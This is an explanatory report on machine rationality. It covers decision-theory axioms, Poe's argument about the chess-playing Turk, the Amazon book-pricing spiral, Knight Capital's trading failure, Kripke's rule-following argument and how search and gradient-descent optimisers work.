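# Whether Machines Act Rationally: Rule-Following, Optimising and Rational Choice

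## The claim and what decision theory means by rational

Decision theory, which is used in philosophy, economics, statistics and computer science, is the study of how to choose among options when their results are uncertain. In decision theory, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a program, and it is rational when its choices serve its preferences as well as its information allows. Everyday usage is looser. People often assume that machines, unlike people, always act rationally because they have no moods, do not tire and cannot disobey. This assumption is much older than the electronic computer, and one of its clearest early uses was in an argument about a chess-playing automaton.

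### Poe's chess player

In the early 1770s the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen exhibited the Turk, as it came to be known, a mechanical man in robes and a turban who sat at a cabinet and played chess against any challenger. Johann Maelzel later acquired it and brought it to the United States in 1826. It was a hoax. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, a human player hid in the cabinet behind sliding panels and moved the figure's arm through a linkage.

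Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and argued in an 1836 essay in the Southern Literary Messenger that a person must be operating it. He was right about that but wrong about how the trick worked. Some of his evidence was good, such as the fact that Maelzel's attendant, Schlumberger, was always missing during games. The New-York Spectator relayed this detail that June in *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player*.

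Poe also gave a much weaker reason. The Turk had lost once or twice, and Poe took the losses as a sign of human agency because a "pure machine", he wrote, "would always win". He reasoned that once an inventor has found the principle that lets a machine play chess, extending it will let the machine win a game, and extending it further will let it win every game. He thought the second extension was no harder in principle than the first, so an inventor who had come that far would hardly have left the work unfinished. Poe concluded that the Turk could not be a machine, since it sometimes lost.

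The opening pages of the essay, reprinted in *E. A. Poe and the Turk* by the chess.com writer batgirl, make it fairly clear where this expectation came from. Poe had Charles Babbage's calculating machine in mind. In a calculation, the data determine the first step, the first step determines the second, and so on to an inevitable result. It is easy to imagine wheels and levers following such a chain. In chess, no move follows necessarily from the one before, so Poe concluded that nothing in Babbage's engine resembled what the Turk appeared to do. He also seems to have supposed that if a machine could play chess, it would play with the certainty of an engine computing navigation tables.

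The argument fails even on its own terms, because if two of Poe's perfected machines played each other, at most one could win. A principle for playing chess also does not include a principle for playing it well. A machine can complete a game using any rule that gives a legal move in every position, but with most such rules it will lose. In a short account of the episode, Library of America (2018) attributes Poe's mistake to overconfidence in the invincibility of technologies built on logic.

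The AI researcher Marvin Minsky gave a more exact diagnosis in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). People who design a machine on logical principles tend to expect it to behave logically. Minsky objects that this confuses how a machine works inside with how it will appear to behave. An engineer can use logical language to describe illogical reasoning. For example, a chess program might only list the legal moves and pick one at random. The processor would carry out these instructions correctly, and every operation would have a complete logical explanation, but the program would play badly.

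### Four readings of the claim

The claim that machines have only ever done what is rational can mean at least four things:

1. The machine executes its instructions faithfully.
2. The machine does well by some given measure of performance.
3. The machine's choices are consistent enough to count as maximising expected utility.
4. The machine acts for reasons.

Faithful execution is the least demanding of these and has the most truth in it. People usually mean this when they repeat Ada Lovelace's remark that machines do only what we order them to do. A machine that is rational in this sense is rule-following, which means it produces the output that a fixed instruction prescribes for the input, whatever the result, as the random chess program does.

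Judging good performance requires a measure, such as games won, minutes saved or diagnoses confirmed. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) surveyed how AI researchers use the word "rational" and found no unified definition, but one common usage is close to good performance. On that usage, behaviour is rational when the agent acts to reach the best outcome, or the best expected outcome when it is uncertain. Poe moved from faithful execution to good performance without noticing the difference.

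Consistency is separate from performance. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi note that economists have come to treat rationality as nearly a synonym for consistency. A chess program that always picked the move most likely to get it checkmated would have a dreadful tournament record, but its choices would be consistent with one another because they would all fit a preference for losing over winning. A program that ranks the same two positions one way on Monday and the other way on Tuesday is inconsistent, but it can still win most of its games if its opponents are weak enough.

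Acting for reasons is more demanding still. Something has to count, for the machine, in favour of an option, and the machine has to choose the option because of it. Consistent choices do not establish that this has happened. The computer scientist Jon Doyle points out in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992) that the theory of rational choice requires an agent only to choose an option that is in fact best by its preferences, not to calculate anything. A fixed rule that always gives the same answer therefore yields a rational choice whenever that answer happens to be the best one. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion may also choose rationally without much thought. Doyle calls such choices implicitly rational, and reserves "explicitly rational" for choices that an agent reaches by calculating and comparing the alternatives. He adds that AI designers normally aim for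 implicit rationality because they expect it to need less computation.

### Why logic is not enough

Logic supplies only part of the standard for rationality, though many people who call machines rational mean that they are logical. Doyle separates a logical conception of rationality, which applies to beliefs and inferences, from an economic conception, which applies to choices. Someone who accepts both a proposition and its contrary is irrational in the logical sense. A person with no contradictory beliefs can still be irrational in the economic sense, for example by repeatedly buying lottery tickets in order to get rich.

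Logic also gives very little guidance on what to do next. An endless number of sound inferences follow from any set of beliefs, and nearly all of them are worthless. The only guidance a purely logical account of thinking provides is, in Doyle's phrase, "If it's sound, do it!" *Must Machines Be Logical?* contains the same complaint, that a logical system without a goal will produce pointless truths forever, such as that if 4 is 5 then pigs can fly. The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) observes in *Foundations of Statistics* that ordinary logic offers little to anyone who must decide without knowing the facts, and that such a person needs criteria for choosing among courses of action. Decision theory attempts to state those criteria.

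### Expected utility and the four axioms

Suppose a delivery robot can take either of two routes to a customer. The short route takes 10 minutes if the street is clear and 40 minutes if it is blocked, and there is a 20% chance of a blockage. The long route always takes 18 minutes. The robot must commit to a route before it can see the street.

Decision theorists call an option of this kind a lottery, meaning a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The short route is the lottery {10 minutes, 0.8; 40 minutes, 0.2}, and the long route is {18 minutes, 1}. A lottery's outcomes can include other lotteries. The notation L₁ ≽ L₂ means the agent ranks L₁ at least as high as L₂. If L₂ ≽ L₁ also holds, the agent is indifferent between the two, written L₁ ∼ L₂. If it does not, the agent strictly prefers L₁, written L₁ ≻ L₂.

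In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on such a ranking. This report follows the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022).

- Completeness: for all L₁ and L₂, either L₁ ≽ L₂ or L₂ ≽ L₁. The agent can compare any two lotteries. It may rank them equal, but it may not fail to rank them.
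- Transitivity: if L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then L₁ ≽ L₃. Rankings do not run in circles.
- Continuity: if L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then there is some number p between 0 and 1 such that L₂ ∼ {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p}. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. For the robot, some gamble between a 10-minute trip and a 40-minute trip must be exactly as good as a certain 18 minutes.
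- Independence: for every L₃ and every p above 0 and up to 1, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}. Mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both options leaves their order unchanged. If there is a 30% chance that the customer will cancel whichever route the robot takes, that chance should not alter which route ranks higher.

The axioms contain no numbers for how good anything is. Those come in with a utility function u, which assigns a real number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

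EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the possible outcomes and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when it can be described as maximising expected utility, meaning that some utility function exists such that L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂). A result of this form is called a representation theorem.

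It is easy to prove that preferences ranked by expected utility satisfy the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because expected utilities are real numbers, any two of which can be compared, and whose ordering is transitive. Continuity holds because a weighted average of a higher and a lower number can take any value between them. Independence holds because mixing L₃ into both options multiplies both expected utilities by p and adds the same amount, (1 − p)EU(L₃), to each, which preserves their order.

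The other direction requires constructing utilities from preferences alone. Take a finite set of outcomes, let b be the best and w the worst, and suppose the agent prefers b to w. By continuity, each outcome x has a probability u(x) such that the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields b with probability u(x) and w otherwise. By independence, the agent remains indifferent when each outcome in a lottery is replaced by its matching gamble. The resulting lottery has only b and w as final prizes, and its total chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ), which is the expected utility of the original lottery. Independence also implies that the agent prefers whichever of two gambles between b and w has the larger chance of b, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility.

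The utility scale is partly conventional. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, gives numbers that represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures. So it makes no sense to call an outcome with utility 10 twice as good as one with utility 5. Comparing the gaps between utilities does make sense, and the theory depends on it. A clear street is four times as likely as a blocked one, so the robot should prefer the long route exactly when cutting the trip from 40 minutes to 18 is worth more than four times as much as cutting it from 18 to 10.

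The theorem concerns a complete ranking of lotteries, including lotteries that nobody will ever offer. How much a record of a machine's actual behaviour can establish about such a ranking is a separate problem. The theorem also leaves open what the utilities are. Realists take them to correspond to something real, such as strength of desire, while formalists regard them as a convenient way to write down preferences. According to the companion entry on expected utility in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an agent that can be represented as maximising expected utility with beliefs that obey the probability axioms can also be represented as having beliefs that violate them and failing to maximise. Something beyond the mathematics is needed to show that the first representation is the true one. This matters for the four readings, because a machine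 could pass every test of consistency and we still would not know whether it acts for reasons.

### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. That suits roulette wheels, but the chance that a street is blocked is not known in advance. Savage dropped the assumption in 1954 and derived both an agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

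Savage starts with states, acts and consequences. States are descriptions of the world that leave nothing relevant out, acts are the options, and a consequence is whatever happens to the agent who takes a given act in a given state. In his example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and ruins the other five if it is rotten. Breaking it into the saucer protects the omelette in either state but leaves a saucer to wash. Throwing it away guarantees a five-egg omelette but wastes an egg if it was good.

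Savage defined likelihood through betting. Suppose an agent prefers one prize to another and has to choose between two bets. The first gives it the better prize if event E happens and the worse prize otherwise, and the second does the same for event F. If the agent prefers the first bet, then E is more likely than F for that agent, and if it is indifferent, the two are equally likely. One could find the robot's probability of a blockage by comparing bets on the street with bets on a draw from a hundred numbered tickets that the robot treats as equally likely. If it would rather bet on a blockage than on tickets 1 to 19, but would rather bet on tickets 1 to 21 than on a blockage, its probability lies between 0.19 and 0.21, whether or not any such number is stored in its memory.

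This requires orderly preferences, and Savage's axioms include counterparts of the four above. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same consequences whenever E does not happen, the preference between them may depend only on their consequences when E happens. Savage proved from the full set of axioms that exactly one probability function fits the agent's judgements of likelihood. He also proved that this function, together with a utility function unique up to the choice of zero and unit, represents the agent's preferences among acts. Expected utility is calculated as before, with the probability of each event in place of the stated odds.

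The result is powerful, but it requires strong assumptions. Savage's agent must have preferences over acts that yield the same outcome in every state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that some of these acts are hard to believe in, such as one that produces total bliss for everyone even in the state where a meteor has wiped out the human race. Savage called the theory highly idealised, and he invited readers to test its maxims by considering how they would react if they noticed they had violated one.

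### Which route is rational?

With these definitions the robot's problem becomes arithmetic, once somebody has settled what the trip is for.

| Route | Street clear (probability 0.8) | Street blocked (probability 0.2) | Expected time | Chance of arriving within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.8 |
| Long | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 |

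Suppose that utility falls by one unit with each minute on the road. The expected time on the short route is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, against 18 on the long one, so the robot should take the short route. Now suppose that the streets and the odds are the same, but the parcel is a hot meal that the customer will refuse after 20 minutes. Arriving in time has utility 1 and arriving late has utility 0. The short route then has an expected utility of 0.8 and the long route 1, so the robot should take the long route.

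The continuity axiom shows exactly where the two verdicts diverge. Suppose the 10-minute trip has a utility of 1 and the 40-minute trip a utility of 0. The short route then has an expected utility of 0.8 for any agent, so the long route is better only if its guaranteed 18-minute trip has a utility above 0.8. If every minute counts equally, that utility is 22/30, or about 0.73, and the short route is better. If only the deadline counts, it is 1, which favours the long route. A customer who likes an early delivery but finds 18 minutes nearly as good as 10 might give it a utility of 0.9. This customer ranks the three arrival times in the same order as someone who counts minutes, but is still better off with the long route.

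Doyle warns that expected utility averages over utilities, not over the quantities on which utilities depend. Engineers who judge a system by its average cost or running time can easily miss this. Doyle compares the mistake to building bicycles for the average rider when the population is an even mix of tall adults and short children.

An onlooker who sees only that the robot took the long route therefore has no grounds to call it irrational. Under the theory, a choice is irrational when it doesn't fit the robot's own ends and beliefs. A robot that cares only about the deadline and believes the odds in the table would be irrational to take the short route. It would also be irrational for a robot to reverse its ranking of the routes because of a possible cancellation that affects both equally. The theory places no requirement on the ends themselves. Someone who prefers giving money to charity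 over lavish dinners, or prefers to die in place of a child, may maximise expected utility by doing so. A robot whose utility rises with every minute of delay would also take the long route, and its choice would be exactly as rational as that of the robot racing to deliver a hot meal.

Rational choice in this sense is also an ideal that real systems seldom reach. The robot has only two routes to compare, but a chess program faces more continuations than any computer could examine in the time allowed. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term bounded rationality for how limited agents choose instead, often by accepting the first option that is good enough. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe four possible targets for AI, as distinguished by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Perfect rationality would mean always maximising expected utility. A system with calculative rationality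 would eventually work out the right choice, though perhaps too late to use it. Bounded rationality is Simon's notion, and bounded optimality means doing as well as the available computation permits. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi favour bounded optimality as the most workable of the four. By that standard, a machine can lose a game of chess and still be rational, a possibility that Poe ruled out.

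Rationality is judged relative to ends, so it matters whose ends they are. Doyle distinguishes an artificial agent's preferences from its utility to its user, who may value patience and convenience, and to its designer, who may care more about how long it lasts and how well it sells. Designers often presume that the agent's preferences match their own. The two can differ because the designer made a mistake or intended the difference, or because the agent's preferences changed through experience. If the customer wants a hot meal but the robot's utility function counts only minutes, the robot acts rationally by taking the short route every time, even though one meal in five will arrive cold.

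## Machines that follow rules

A household thermostat is one of the simplest machines that follow their instructions exactly, and for most of the winter it controls the heating as a sensible person would. It is therefore a good test of how closely following instructions is related to rationality.

### A thermostat and a short program

Suppose a homeowner sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. In older models, a strip of two bonded metals bends as the air cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. At 19.5 degrees the strip has bent far enough to close an electrical contact, which starts the boiler. The strip straightens as the air warms, until at 20.5 degrees the contact opens and the boiler stops. Between those temperatures the boiler stays as it was, which prevents it from switching on and off every few seconds.

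A thermostat only follows a rule. When a certain condition holds, it takes a set action. It does not rank a warm room against a cold one or weigh either against the price of gas. Philosophers disagree about whether a thermostat has beliefs about the temperature, but its mechanism works the same way whichever view is right.

A simple program can work like this too. *Computational Implementation* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's three-step version of Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two others exactly:

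1. Divide m by n and let r be the remainder.
2. If r is 0, stop. The answer is n.
3. Otherwise replace m with n and n with r, and go back to step 1.

The program divides 48 by 18, which leaves a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6. The program never compares 6 with other candidates or evaluates whether it is a good answer. A mathematician can prove that the procedure always ends with the right number, but the program doesn't include that proof.

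Machines like these can match a rational agent for as long as conditions suit the rule, and their choices are then implicitly rational in Doyle's sense. Suppose the delivery robot now has no utilities or probabilities, only an instruction to use the short route. For a customer who counts every minute, this is the right choice when the chance of a blocked street is 20%. If the chance is q, the short route takes 10(1 − q) + 40q = 10 + 30q minutes on average, which beats the long route's 18 minutes only while q is below 8/30, or about 27%. At 20%, an agent that maximises expected utility would also use the short route, so someone watching the two could not tell them apart. If roadworks raise the chance to 50%, the short route averages 25 minutes. The agent will then switch to the long route if it knows about the roadworks, while the robot will keep using the short one.

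The robot's mistake may be excusable, because nobody told it about the roadworks, but a rule-following machine can also go wrong when it has the relevant information. If someone leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will run the boiler all night, because its rule doesn't use earlier readings. A room that is still at 15 degrees after six hours of heating probably has an open window or a broken radiator. An agent with the same thermometer, a memory and some knowledge of houses could work this out and decide whether to keep burning gas.

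### The $23 million book

Many online shops set prices by rules of this kind. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers can use software to keep their price a set amount, such as $1, below their rivals'. If a seller wants to offer the cheapest copy, the software will usually set much the same price as the seller would after checking the market by hand.

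In 2011 two sellers' pricing rules together raised the price of an out-of-print book on Amazon to more than $1 million. The biologist Michael Eisen describes the case in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A researcher in his laboratory wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a work on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. The sellers of the new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were established businesses with thousands of customer ratings.

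Eisen watched the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. After n rounds, a price that started at p₀ stands at p₀ × 1.268ⁿ. The table applies the two factors to the prices on the first day.

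| Rounds after the first sighting | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 1 | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 2 | $2.78 million | $3.54 million |
| 6 | $7.21 million | $9.16 million |
| 10 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

Eisen saw the higher price reach $3,536,675.57 by the end of the second day and peak at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The peak was 6.70 times the earlier price, the same increase that eight rounds produce.

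Neither rule is foolish on its own. Eisen supposes that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small margin. He guesses that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have had to buy the book elsewhere, so it needed a price well above the competition. If either seller had kept its price fixed, the other would have adjusted its price once and stopped. The prices kept rising because the product of the two factors was greater than 1. If both sellers had used profnath's factor, the product would have been below 1 and the price would have halved in about 200 rounds.

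Eisen inferred the rules from the prices and never saw the code, but his formula predicts prices to five significant digits, so there is little doubt about the rules. The sellers' motives are less certain, but it is safe to assume that both would rather have sold a book for $100 than offered one for $23 million that nobody would buy. Eisen's laboratory wanted a copy, so they had a likely customer. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed. The rule at bordeebook, which had worked correctly throughout, soon set its price at $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's.

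### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost heavily when its order-routing software flooded the market with trades that no customer had asked for. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, explains how this happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the order's findings.

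The router, called SMARS, took in customers' orders, known as parent orders, and sent smaller child orders to the exchanges to fill them. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which used a counter to add up the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg, if used, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was full.

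In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, and it reused the yes/no flag that had once activated that function. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. A "yes" now started the new code on seven servers but still started Power Peg on the eighth.

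The seven updated servers handled the first orders of 1 August correctly. On the eighth server, Power Peg sent out child orders in rapid sequence, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but this information never reached SMARS. In one attempt at a repair, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven updated servers, so flagged orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

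The fault lasted about 45 minutes. SMARS responded to 212 customer orders with more than 4 million trades, nearly 19,000 for each order, involving 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and short positions, which are bets on a fall in price, of $3.15 billion in others. It lost over $460 million and later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the regulator's charges (SEC, 2013).

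Every server followed its code. Power Peg was written to send child orders until the counter showed that the parent order was full, but it no longer received updates from the counter. A person at Knight who could see the filled orders would have stopped at once, whatever their appetite for risk. Yet the SEC calls the Power Peg code "defective", and it was, by the standard of what Knight wanted. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that every judgement that a machine has malfunctioned depends on a standard of this sort.

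### Kripke on machines and malfunction

Kripke argued that a machine's physical behaviour does not determine which rule it is following. This was part of his argument against functionalism, the theory that mental states resemble the states of a program running on a computer. He set out the argument in a long footnote to a 1982 book on Wittgenstein and in lectures two years later. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs it from a transcript.

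Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, illustrates the problem with a function that Kripke called "quus". If x and y are both below 57, x quus y is the same as x + y. Otherwise, it is 5. Suppose a machine that seems to add has never received a number as large as 57, so every answer it has given fits both addition and quus. Someone now enters 68 and 57, and it returns 5. That is the correct answer for quus, so the machine has malfunctioned only if it is an adding machine.

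Testing the machine on larger numbers cannot settle which rule it follows, because any real machine has limited storage and will eventually wear out, so it can handle only finitely many inputs. Burgess describes a function called "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some limit and 0 otherwise. The limit is a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. No calculator will ever receive an input on which multiplication and nultiplication differ, so its behaviour will always fit both.

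Kripke rejects another natural explanation, that a calculator multiplies because it would give the correct product if it never malfunctioned, and Burgess considers his reply the most important step in the argument. An object malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and physics does not describe what objects are supposed to do. A machine can malfunction only as an implementation of a particular program, so the same stuck gear may be a fault in a machine for multiplying and a working part in a machine for something else. The philosopher Jeff Buechner explains the circularity in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011): we cannot idealise a machine's behaviour without knowing which function it computes, which we can tell only by idealising its behaviour.

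We usually know what a machine is for, so we seldom notice that its behaviour alone doesn't determine which of its outputs are mistakes. A calculator's designer meant it to multiply, so a wrong product is an error. If the same device had fallen from the sky, in Kripke's phrase, we could describe everything it did but would have no grounds for calling any output a mistake.

### Stabler's reply

The computer scientist Edward Stabler heard one of Kripke's lectures and published a reply. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, claims that a small addition to the standard account of computing rescues it without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, quotes the definition that Stabler proposed. It has two parts:

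- There is a scheme, In, for reading the system's physical inputs as inputs to a function f, and another, Out, for reading its physical outputs as values of f.
- The laws of physics guarantee that, in certain circumstances and if the system operated normally for long enough, any physical input i would lead to a physical output o such that Out(o) = f(In(i)).

Stabler's example is a wire that carries electrical pulses from one end to the other. If three pulses go in, three come out. If we read each sequence of pulses as a number, the wire computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. A real wire will eventually fail, but the definition concerns only what it would do if it kept working normally.

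Ramos-Díaz, following Buechner, objects that "normally" assumes what Stabler has to prove. Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses and produces nothing when it receives more. Someone might have built it to compute "quidentity", which returns the number received up to the wire's limit and 0 beyond it. The wire would then be working normally if it received eleven pulses and produced none, and producing eleven would be a fault.

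The objection succeeds, but it does not refute all of Stabler's reply. An engineer can state the operating conditions in physical terms, such as the wire's thickness and temperature, without mentioning any function. Physics then determines what the wire would do under those conditions. The wire computes quidentity if the conditions describe it as it is, and identity if they describe an improved wire with no limit. Each answer is objective, but we cannot use physics to choose between the descriptions. The obvious reason for choosing the improved wire is that the builder wanted identity.

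Some philosophers would choose by simplicity instead, since identity is a simpler function than quidentity. According to Burgess, Kripke replied that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and that a human measure would itself need interpreting. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis answer that some functions are more natural than others whatever people think, which Burgess finds hard to believe. Simplicity seems a reasonable guide when the rival rule is as contrived as nultiplication, but it works badly for Knight's eighth server. "Keep sending child orders" is simpler than "send child orders until the parent order is full" and fits what the server did, so by the test of simplicity the server was not faulty.

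Despite Kripke's argument, engineers can still predict what a circuit will do, and a manufacturer's specification normally settles what counts as an error. Buechner, in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018), warns that we may never know what computers are unless someone solves the problem Kripke raised. That seems too pessimistic if we accept that people supply the standard. Buechner leaves open which users have the authority to supply it, but this made no difference at Knight, where everybody wanted the orders to stop. Ramos-Díaz and Feser also use Kripke's argument against the view that human thought is wholly physical, which is a separate and much more contested step.

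### What faithful execution amounts to

On the first reading, the claim about machines is that they have only ever executed their instructions faithfully. Whether this is true depends on what determines the instructions. If the designer's intention does, the claim is false, because machines have often failed to do what their designers intended. Gears jam, components melt, and every physical machine eventually breaks down. An adding machine that returns 5 for 68 + 57 because of a stuck gear has not done what its designer built it to do.

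A defender of the claim might set hardware faults aside and take the instructions to be the code as written. The claim is then nearly true, and the two pricing programs and Knight's router are examples of it. But it is then a claim about the reliability of electronic components, and it gives an owner no reason to expect a sensible price for a book, or to expect the orders to stop once a customer has the shares.

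The last way to save the claim is to count whatever a machine does as its rule. Then no machine has ever failed to follow its instructions, not even the adding machine with the stuck gear, and neither has a stone rolling down a hill. We learn almost nothing about machines from a claim that no behaviour could contradict, and we cannot use it to distinguish a working thermostat from a broken one.

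## Machines that optimise

Unlike a thermostat, a route planner compares possible answers before it gives one. It generates routes from a depot to a customer, scores each by its travel time in minutes, and returns the fastest. This score is the planner's objective, the quantity by which a search or training process ranks candidates. An optimiser is a process that searches among candidates for one that scores well on an objective.

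The planner still follows rules at the level of its code, because the processor executes every instruction exactly, as it does with Euclid's algorithm. But the instructions are for generating and comparing routes, and none of them specifies a particular route to return, so the planner's answer changes when the map does.

### Looking ahead in a board game

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the engineer Claude Shannon (1950) dismissed Poe's argument about the Turk as a non sequitur and explained how a computer could play a fairly good game by searching.

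Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The program generates the nine resulting positions and scores them with a formula. Shannon's formula counts 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small adjustments for weak pawns and mobility. High scores favour White. In his example, Black's best reply leaves White with +1 after one move, −7 after another and −6 after the third, so the program plays the move that leads to +1. It would do the same if another reply to the −7 move led to +20, because Black would not choose that reply. This method is called minimax because the program maximises the score, assuming that the opponent will minimise it.

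Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, used the same method in a checkers program. As Samuel described it in 1959, the program chose a move like this:

1. It generated every legal move, every reply and every answer to the reply, which usually meant looking at least three moves ahead.
2. Where a capture was pending it looked further, up to 20 moves ahead, because a score taken in the middle of an exchange is misleading.
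3. It scored the positions at the end of each line, mainly by comparing the two sides' pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men.
4. It carried the scores back to the current position by minimax and played the move with the best result.

Samuel's checkers program took about 30 seconds a move. It used the piece count as a proxy for winning because it could not search far enough ahead to determine who would win. Samuel estimated that exploring checkers completely would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, which would take 10²¹ centuries at three choices per billionth of a second.

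A search of this kind optimises only what is in its objective. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win, so the program found a winning score along every path, and nothing in the score favoured the path that finished the game. Samuel fixed this by shrinking the score slightly for each move of look-ahead, which made quick wins worth more than slow ones. He also pointed out that if the programmer reversed the sign of the piece count and changed nothing else, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and that with learning it would only get better at giving its pieces away.

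### Gradient descent on a model

A checkers program can list its possible moves, but in machine learning the candidates are usually sets of numbers that can take any value, so no program could list them all. Gradient descent starts with one set and repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that improves the objective.

Suppose an engineer wants the delivery robot to slow down as it approaches an obstacle. A policy is a complete specification of what a system does in each situation it can meet, and the robot's policy for obstacles is

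speed = w × distance

where w is a number, called a parameter, that training has to set. The engineer has two examples from a careful human driver, who travels at 1 metre per second when 2 metres from an obstacle and at 2 metres per second when 4 metres away. The objective is the sum of the squared differences between the robot's speeds and the driver's, and a lower value is better:

L(w) = (2w − 1)² + (4w − 2)² = 5(2w − 1)²

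The slope of L at any w is 20(2w − 1). A negative slope means raising w reduces the error. At each step the training program multiplies the slope by a small number, here 0.01, and subtracts the result from w.

| Step | w | Error L(w) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 3.200 | −16.0 |
| 1 | 0.260 | 1.152 | −9.6 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.415 | −5.8 |
| 3 | 0.414 | 0.149 | −3.5 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.0001 | −0.1 |

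Each step moves the parameter 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, the value that matches both examples. A large neural network can have billions of parameters instead of one, and the training program calculates a slope for each and adjusts them all together.

### The optimiser and the optimised system

The training program is an optimiser, but the robot is only an optimised system, meaning that an optimiser produced it and it need not search for anything itself. On the street the robot multiplies a distance by 0.5. It doesn't compare speeds, and it stores neither the driver's examples nor the error formula. It follows a rule, as the thermostat does. On an icy road a careful driver would go more slowly, but the robot will approach an obstacle at its usual speed. The engineer could add a temperature sensor and some winter examples and retrain it, but the robot cannot do this for itself.

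A trained system that performs well is not necessarily weighing up alternatives when it acts, because the search may have finished during training. In *Selection vs Control*, the AI researcher Abram Demski quotes a definition that makes the same point with a bottle cap, which people have optimised to keep water in but which runs no search. Samuel's program, by contrast, searched every time it moved. A trained system can also run its own search, and the objective of that search may differ from the one used in training.

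### Selection and control

Some systems reliably reach a target without comparing candidates, and people disagree about whether to call this optimisation. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* starts with a short program that finds the square root of 2 by using gradient descent to minimise (x² − 2)², from an initial estimate of 1. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer after such interference.

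Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when disturbed. Builders working on a house form such a system, since they will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight. A tree is another, because it can sprout a new trunk after being cut down, although it cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. Billiard balls are not an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because a molecule placed outside will not get back in.

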